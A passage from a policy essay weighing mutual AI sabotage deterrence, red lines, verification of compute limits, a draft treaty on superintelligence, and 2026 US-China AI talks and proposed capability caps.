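These measures would require governments to leave some of their most valuable infrastructure exposed on purpose. After Iran's attacks in the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates instead began planning to disperse and protect its AI campus. It was not in a mutual standoff with another AI power, but its reaction suggests that governments will try to escape this kind of vulnerability once they have experienced it. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists and other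 rogue actors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this is hard to combine with MAIM, because security would have to be strong enough to keep such groups out yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the project.

### Where to draw the line

Nuclear powers know that a missile launch will bring retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no equally clear red line. A developer could approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seemed worth a war, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

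Hendrycks has proposed the intelligence recursion as a red line. MIRI quotes a post in which he described thousands of AIs doing fully automated research and said this would "likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". Under this red line, a developer could keep training better coding assistants as long as people still directed the research.

MIRI replies that this is about as late as anyone could draw the line. An AI that can write software with little help may need only a small change to do AI research, so outsiders would have little time between the first warning sign and a decisive advantage. They could also fail to notice when the line is crossed, because AI's contribution to research grows smoothly. A developer may not know in advance what its next model will be able to do, and can improve the model considerably after the main training run, while a foreign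 government would have to judge all this from a distance.

A central disagreement is how fast a recursion would go. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to intervene. They add that if this is wrong, the inspections MAIM encourages could support an earlier red line. But months may not be long for a government that first has to agree on what it is seeing. Washington's rule on rented computing came seven months after DeepSeek's V4, even though the rule carried no risk of war.

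The gradual approach that MIRI describes may also have begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that AI agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering and that these are arguably the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle. If so, American companies are already on a path with the proposed red line somewhere along it, and the US government has not treated each step as a provocation.

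Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive. No rival has tested them by shutting down the US power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO hasn't announced what would make it shoot one down, yet Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if it expected no response.

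These examples show that a threat can work when its exact threshold is unclear. But in both of them the defender would know that something had happened, because a blackout is obvious and an aircraft appears on radar. An intelligence recursion would consist of many AI systems writing code and running experiments, which satellites cannot see, so it could take place inside a data center that looked the same as it had the week before. Washington and Beijing could leave their thresholds vague and still deter each other, but each would need some way to learn what the other was doing.

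### False alarms and missed warnings

Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes what could happen if a government misjudges a rival's AI progress. In a false alarm, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing ahead, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing project. China might then retaliate. A missed warning could be just as serious. American spies might fail to notice a powerful new model design, and China might reach superintelligence first.

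Arnold argues that the things outsiders can observe best, such as chips, computing power and data centers, are poor proxies for progress. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, although their government had been watching Chinese AI for years. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites, and Arnold doubts that spies could follow them all.

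Rapid progress would leave even less time for checking. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government fears that the other is about to attack and so considers attacking first. Waiting for better evidence might mean permanent defeat, so a fearful government could decide that attacking and facing retaliation was the smaller risk.

Spying could make matters worse. Agents who monitor a laboratory's progress can also steal its methods, so the laboratory's government may not believe that they are only monitoring. It could respond with more secrecy or with false information to make its programme look less advanced.

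Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM did not create the danger and that its inspections and early warnings should reduce it. This is a fair reply to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world in which rivals ignore each other's progress, but it is less convincing against those who want governments to renounce sabotage. A misread report seems more likely to end in an attack if a government has trained its forces to sabotage foreign data centers and announced that it will do so.

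Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government may need inspections to learn that its rival has crossed the line, and it must know that before it can credibly threaten to respond. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in. MIRI notes that this would look like blackmail, which states have reason to resist. A government under threat may also fear, as Iran says it does, that inspections would guide an attack.

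Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as the more realistic way to get inspections started. Governments will not rush to open their data centers without a strong reason, but fear of sabotage might give them one. They also point to early technical work on checking where chips are and on using AI to inspect data centers. Arnold objects that such tools may not be ready before AI passes the critical thresholds.

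### What sabotage could achieve

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that attacks would reliably succeed. A developer could rebuild a damaged data center, move its training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. A nuclear missile that reaches its target will almost certainly destroy it, but nobody has reported the result of an attempt to sabotage a frontier training run.

MIRI describes the limits of each method of sabotage. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice serious interference and could restart from an earlier copy. A computer worm could destroy hardware, but even Stuxnet damaged only about a tenth of Iran's centrifuges, and a data center's staff could cut the power before a worm spread to most of the chips. Missiles would have to hit enough sites to matter, and everyone would know about the attack.

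Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a subtler attack, in which the developer finishes training without noticing anything wrong and gets a disappointing model. Both accounts could be right, because a large drop in performance would be conspicuous, while a small one might escape notice but would hinder the developer less.

Abecassis has some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. Progress slowed, but he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop it in any game. He calls this a limited sample, and a game's outcome depends partly on what its designers assume about sabotage.

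RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a problem of scale in an early commentary on the paper. Mazarr restates in his later essay that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against a plan to stop a country's AI development altogether. To interrupt one very large run, an attacker might need to disable only a few sites, because few have enough chips for it. The developer could then continue more slowly on its remaining chips.

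Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development is still easy to disrupt. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but spending time and money on protection would slow its research.

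A delay may be enough for a state that only wants to keep up. Delaney counts MAIM attacks as effective if they delay American AI development by at least six months. In April 2025, he and Wildeford estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, so a delay that long could in principle let China catch up.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined developer. A government that defies the threat risks little more than the project it would lose by giving in. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success, and sabotage would cut this to 25%. Abandoning the project would cut it to zero, so if nothing else is at stake, the developer does better to continue. To change that calculation, the attacker has to threaten something beyond the project, which means moving toward the most dangerous step on the ladder.

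Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against such a government. The threat might steer it away from an intelligence recursion and toward slower methods, and make it spend money on protection. If it hardened its data centers and refused to talk, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. They do not believe that a state would, in practice, pursue dominance at any cost if it expected a strong response.

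### When a threat is credible

The attacker would also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be a more serious provocation. A Chinese government might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centers. A defender of MAIM, commenting under their article, conceded that a state could plausibly escape the standoff this way, though he thought doing so would be destabilizing.

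Hendrycks and Khoja say attitudes will change as governments grasp what is at stake. RAND researchers had described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is coercive and that the threat is self-defense. But the developer's government may sincerely regard its training run as ordinary commerce, and would then see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

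A simple inequality with invented numbers can illustrate how these arguments fit together. None of the writers discussed here uses it. Carrying out a threat is worthwhile for the attacker only if

q × s × L > E.

Here q is the probability the attacker assigns to the run being decisive, meaning that it will be disastrous for the attacker unless someone stops it. The probability that sabotage works is s, the loss it would avert is L, and the expected loss from escalation is E. The threat is credible only if the developer thinks the inequality holds.

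Suppose L is 100 and s is 0.5. If the attacker sees a one in ten chance that the run is decisive (q = 0.1), the left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so the threat is credible only if E is below 5. If q rises to 0.8, that limit rises to 40. The attacker has the same weapons and the same amount to lose in both cases, but it knows much more about the run in the second.

Detecting more runs does not have this effect. Suppose that 2 of every 100 large runs are decisive. A government that finds all 100 but cannot tell them apart can give each one only a 0.02 chance (q) of being decisive, and it should attack only if E is below 1. Better satellites would not help, because the government has already found every run.

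Now suppose the government recruits informants inside the developers. They raise the alarm for 90% of decisive runs, but also, by mistake, for 10% of the others. Because there are so many ordinary runs, most alarms are still false. The probability that a run is decisive after an alarm is

q = (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16,

which allows an E of about 8. If the informants wrongly raised the alarm for only 0.5% of ordinary runs, q would be about 0.79 and the limit on E about 39. They would still miss one decisive run in ten. The government could catch more of those by acting on weaker signs, but then it would get more false alarms.

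Nuclear weapons affect the other side of the inequality. Suppose nuclear war would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm, ten times as much as losing the AI race. Leaving aside the other downsides of sabotage, the attacker could accept at most a 4% chance that sabotage would lead to nuclear war if q = 0.8, and only 0.5% if q = 0.1. This risk largely disappears if the target has no nuclear weapons or powerful protector, and a government might then act on much weaker evidence, as Israel did in Syria in 2007.

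*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar result for a nuclear standoff. It calculates how valuable victory must be before a first strike is worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

In this formula, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage if it does not, and I is a fixed cost of acting. If I is negligible and D is 1,000, V must exceed about 111 when π is 0.9, but 9,000 when π is 0.1. The paper contrasts this result with the AI race, where it assumes that the winner would dominate completely and the loser could not strike back. That assumption describes the end of the race, but an attacker that sabotages a data center before then still faces whatever nuclear weapons the developer's country has.

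The steps of the ladder also differ in their chance of working (s) and the harm from escalation (E). Suppose s is 20% and E is 2 for a cyberattack, while s is 70% and E is 30 for a missile strike. With L at 100, the cyberattack becomes worthwhile once q passes 0.1, but the strike only once q passes about 0.43. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' preference for starting low on the ladder. It also shows why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry about developers that become very resistant to hackers and covert sabotage. Rivals could then threaten those developers only with missiles, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable.

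The value of L is perhaps the most contested. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would necessarily bring world domination, because rivals might stay close behind, steal the model or keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that a country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match humans at a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically dominate the others. If leaders come to believe these arguments, threats of sabotage will lose credibility.

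If leaders instead believe that falling behind would mean subjugation, L may approach the harm of a nuclear war. With L at 1,000 and s at 0.5, even a q of 0.1 would justify an E of up to 50. The threat would then be highly credible, but nine out of ten attacks at that level of confidence would hit runs that were not decisive. Convincing governments that superintelligence is a mortal danger could therefore make MAIM a better deterrent but also make a war over a false alarm more likely.

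Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement. It matters that the explosion would be evident, as the threat was in Cuba, where American reconnaissance aircraft had photographed the missile sites and officials knew what the missiles were for.

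Delaney has estimated the likelihood of the whole sequence, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment at about 70%. If it did, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and he notes that China might be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. A 25% chance is still considerable for a conflict between nuclear powers, but it is far too low for either government to rely on MAIM for its safety.

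### Restraint and preparation in 2026

Mazarr proposes nearly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and would hide, disperse and defend their data centers so that neither could gain much by breaking the promise. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when a country had to either attack or submit. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with defenses against the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce.

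Frelinger and Mueller say that their strategy would not restrict the pace of AI progress. Mazarr's would not either, and hidden or dispersed data centers would leave outsiders with less visibility and less leverage. A government that mainly fears a preventive war might accept that, but one that fears what a rival's next training run could produce would have given up its means of stopping that run in return for a promise.

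The American think tank CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might act to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the report, includes strikes on Chinese data centers among the options that the government should study. This advice does not establish American policy. Stokes also warns that AGI's emergence may be neither sudden nor observable, so an exercise might mainly show how little evidence a president would have for such a decision.

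Diplomacy may be a safer way to explain red lines. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could help each side learn what the other fears, but a government that described its red lines precisely would also tell its rival how far it could safely go.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders can monitor these far more easily than automated research, and would have years to respond. But most large data centers will never produce a decisive model, so any one of them is unlikely to be a mortal threat. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country for crossing such an early red line would therefore be hard to believe, even though the crossing would be easy to see.

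## The proposal to limit training by treaty, and states that refuse to join

A rival might be more willing to respect an early red line it had agreed to, so supporters of a treaty want governments to accept limits in advance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers wrote a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers concede that the political will to adopt them does not exist today.

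A treaty would make visibility more useful, because a government that has accepted a limit has to let others look more closely than a satellite can. Under the draft, an outside analyst who finds a data center would also only have to establish that a group of chips exceeds a certain size and is missing from a register, whereas without a treaty she has to work out whether the model in training could be decisive.

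### What members would accept

Members would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to fine-tune, or further train, an existing model. Nobody can recall models whose weights are public, but changing them substantially takes many chips. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

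These limits are very low by current standards. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the maximum computation, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. A low limit also gives other governments some warning, because a developer would exceed it long before finishing a frontier run. The table below uses their estimates of the time to reach the limit, assuming 8-bit calculations at half of full speed. Multiplying by 500 gives the time for a run the size of Grok 4's.

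| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training | Most useful evidence for foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days | Satellites, power use, chip sales, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 19 months | Satellites, power use, chip sales, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
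| 100 | 117 days | 160 years | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | 1,000 years | Chip sales, smuggling investigations, whistleblowers |

Any group of chips larger than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Each member state would have 120 days to register the location, type and number of its chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Most large data centers could stay where they were, under private ownership. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to their installation at a declared site. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

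Members would also forbid most research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in less than six years developers could train a model as good as Grok 4 without exceeding the limit. This ban would be harder to verify than the limit on chips. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so governments could interview many of them and track where they work. But a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a new method without anyone noticing.

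### What inspections and instruments would add

Satellites can help reveal an undeclared data center, but they cannot confirm that a declared one is obeying the limit. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider this the central difficulty, because a government has no reliable way to learn what another country's chips are computing without that country's cooperation. They concluded that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on the computations in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

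Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and treat satellite images only as a supplement. Each layer could eventually be enough to verify compliance, and combining several would make cheating harder.

| Layer | What it could add | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has computed | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
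| Taps on the network between chips | A check that the data exchanged matches the declared work | Needs development; might fit existing chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | A check on whether declared work accounts for the computing done | Needs development; might fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of hidden sites or false declarations | Could start soon; depends on how loyal the staff are to the project |
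| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Evidence collected without the other state's consent | In use already; hard for third countries to check |

Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first author, had earlier surveyed verification methods with Lisa Thiergart in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They concluded that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. This would establish where the chips were, which no one outside China knows about Huawei's chips, but not what they were computing. Most other methods need years of development.

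Limiting the connections between chips is one of the more promising options. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data center. The slow link could carry text answers to users, but not the large updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and access to the site for inspectors. Another option is a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check its work. They think engineers could design and test one type in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips.

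In another method, called compute accounting, the operator declares every job, and inspectors check the declarations by repeating a sample of the jobs. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned run. The draft's low limit makes this hard. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a banned run in 1.2 days, or about 4% of a month, so its operator would have to explain more than 96% of the site's chip time. At a site ten times larger, the operator would have to explain more than 99.6%. A patient developer could also spread a banned run across several months of unexplained time.

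Close inspection may also expose military or commercial secrets, and a government at war can cite that risk to keep inspectors out, as Iran did with nuclear inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, checked by both sides, where software could test a country's confidential records against the rules and report only whether the country had complied. The draft treaty also lets sensitive sites admit fewer foreigners and rely more on instruments. Scher and colleagues concede that other members might think this unfair. It would also leave human oversight weakest at the military sites that rivals trust least.

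### A non-member builds a large cluster

Suppose a country outside the treaty, with no nuclear weapons or chip industry, starts building a data center for 20,000 H100-equivalents. Once it is running, a training run there could exceed the treaty's limit in about 14 hours and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in a little over nine months.

Treaty members might first notice a non-member's chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, so the country would have to use chips bought before the treaty or smuggle in new ones. Smuggling would be riskier than it was for DeepSeek's suppliers, because a member's register and cameras should soon reveal that registered chips were missing. These checks would not expose chips that no member had ever registered.

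Satellites would be the next source of evidence. The hall would use about 20 megawatts, and the program in Koopmanschap and Barten's test found every data center above 10 megawatts. A worker might also report the project, since members would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. The country could instead link twenty clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents each, which satellites would be much less likely to find. The draft encourages members to look for such projects in non-member countries but does not require them to.

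The evidence would go to the treaty's technical body, which would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China. These two countries would initially make up the Executive Council and would have to agree on its decisions. The Council could ask the builder to explain the site. It could also call a "challenge inspection", which requires a member to open a suspected site within 24 hours. The non-member has not agreed to such inspections and could refuse.

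Coalition members would then normally try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, Article XII would allow any member to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of the chips and military strikes. In an emergency, a member could skip the earlier steps. It would not need the Council's permission, but it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking, why, and under what conditions it would stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

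This process could fail if states disagree about what the hall is for. Article XII requires credible evidence that the builder is pursuing superintelligence or is about to. Scher and colleagues reduce the problem by presuming that intention whenever someone breaks the training limits without authorization. But nothing has been trained in an unfinished hall, so the presumption would not apply, and the owner could say the hall was for a national cloud service. Members could partly rebut this by noting that the draft lets non-members rent monitored chips in member countries, so a government that only wanted cloud services would not need 20,000 chips of its own.

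The process could also stall if the builder were an ally of the United States or China, because that power could prevent the Council from acting. The other power could still act alone under Article XII, but the builder's protector might dispute that the action was necessary and consider itself free to retaliate.

The non-member would not be bound by the promise against retaliation either. Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right to self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would probably deny that building a data center is one. This might make little difference against a weak, isolated country. For example, Israel attacked Syria's reactor without a treaty permitting it.

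Before any strike, the treaty would do most to stop this project by making chips hard to buy or replace. Today a Chinese supplier with chips to spare might sell to a customer that Washington had refused. If China joined the treaty, that customer would have almost nowhere left to buy them. The coalition would also need Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML. China would be unlikely to let Taiwan sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear material, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's plants although Taiwan does not belong to the NPT.

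Membership would also have advantages, since a member could keep its chips and buy more if it accepted monitoring. The UAE accepted a similar bargain when it gave up Chinese suppliers for American chips. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. That seems plausible for countries that mainly want to use AI, but less so for one that wants AI for its own defense and distrusts both the United States and China.

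### Whether the great powers would sign and stay

Neither the United States nor China has said that it would accept a treaty like the one proposed, and a treaty that restrained only smaller states would leave out most frontier AI development. According to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the World Economic Forum that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. The United States would also have to give up its lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the treaty's drawbacks, along with the loss of useful new AI models and the risk that governments would abuse their powers to monitor researchers.

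The great powers would also keep their existing chips, so either could resume training quickly if it expelled the inspectors. At the speed assumed above, the chips now at Horinger would need about ten weeks to match Grok 4's training, and those at Colossus 2 about five days. China would therefore have much less time than the United States to respond if the other broke the treaty, although China would probably use other sites besides its largest. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and their factories, which might give the world a decade or more of warning. They rejected this because it would also end many harmless uses of AI, and they hope that close monitoring will be enough.

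If a member broke the rules, another member could complain to the Council. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete four banned runs in that time. The Council could then call for sanctions or require the accused to give up hardware, but the draft does not stop a Council member from vetoing a decision against itself. If the United States or China cheated, the other could be left with the same dangerous options it would have without a treaty.

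Either could also leave the treaty. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, which nobody could easily force a nuclear power to do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban a class of missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in each other's data centers. Chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the largest data centers could move to other countries that would seize them if their owner left the treaty. These arrangements would give even a smaller member leverage over a great power's training run, which no existing proposal based on satellites does. But governments would have to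 trust the switches not to malfunction or fall into the wrong hands, and a great power might consider them a bigger threat than a rival's AI.

The usual reply to all these objections is that governments will accept more once they are frightened enough. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, led rivals to cooperate quickly, and suggest that a near-disaster with AI might do the same. If leaders believed that losing control of AI could kill their own citizens, cheating would also become less attractive, because the cheater would share the danger. This argument about motives is reasonable, but it depends on both governments reaching that conclusion at about the same time, and a government that thinks it can control the technology may still want to be first.

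Waiting for a crisis would make the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues drafted it assuming that running existing models would not greatly advance research toward superintelligence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Inspectors may therefore need to check what deployed models are working on, as well as whether a site is training new ones. Scher and colleagues are much less sure how to check deployed models.

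### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The talks between the United States and China are still far from a treaty. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue. Both sides planned the next exchange for November. They also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

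In late November, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that people should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time.

Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to their treaty, which starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels. The two countries would then notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centers, and only after that negotiate binding limits. The 2026 agreements cover some of the first steps on this path. Advance notice of training runs would probably do more for visibility than the incident channel, because a government would learn of a run before it began and could compare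 the notice with what its own satellites and spies had found.

There is little sign yet of the shared fear that the treaty would need. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. Xi's statement is compatible with a treaty, but also with China developing AI as fast as the United States. People in the industry seem more worried. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development.

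### Limits on capability instead of computing power

Two American companies have since discussed limits based on what a model can do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

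OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a measurement that could help set the limits. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes it as perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not go below an agreed loss until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

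Loss has an advantage over FLOP as a measure of progress, because it should fall when a better algorithm lets a developer train a stronger model with the same amount of compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

But outsiders can see far less of a model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text. An analyst can roughly estimate a site's computing power from its cooling equipment, but nothing about the building reveals the loss of a model inside. She could guess the loss from the computing power, since more training generally lowers it, but the guess would miss the efficiency gains that make the loss worth measuring. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its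 position, so they evidently could not learn as much from outside.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which it published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measurements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called the loss an excellent research tool but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so a model could become more capable without its loss changing.

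In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that openly published models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about 52% of the overall pace for leading open models. If the same held for the best private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that it may not, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other ways of improving their models.

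Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. The evaluators could check a reported loss by running the model on text it had not seen. Inspectors could run the same test under a treaty, in a data center that both sides trusted, and this might be simpler than accounting for months of chip time. But the test would work only on models that a developer handed over. To find out whether a developer had secretly trained a better model, inspectors would still need to know where its chips were and how they had been used.
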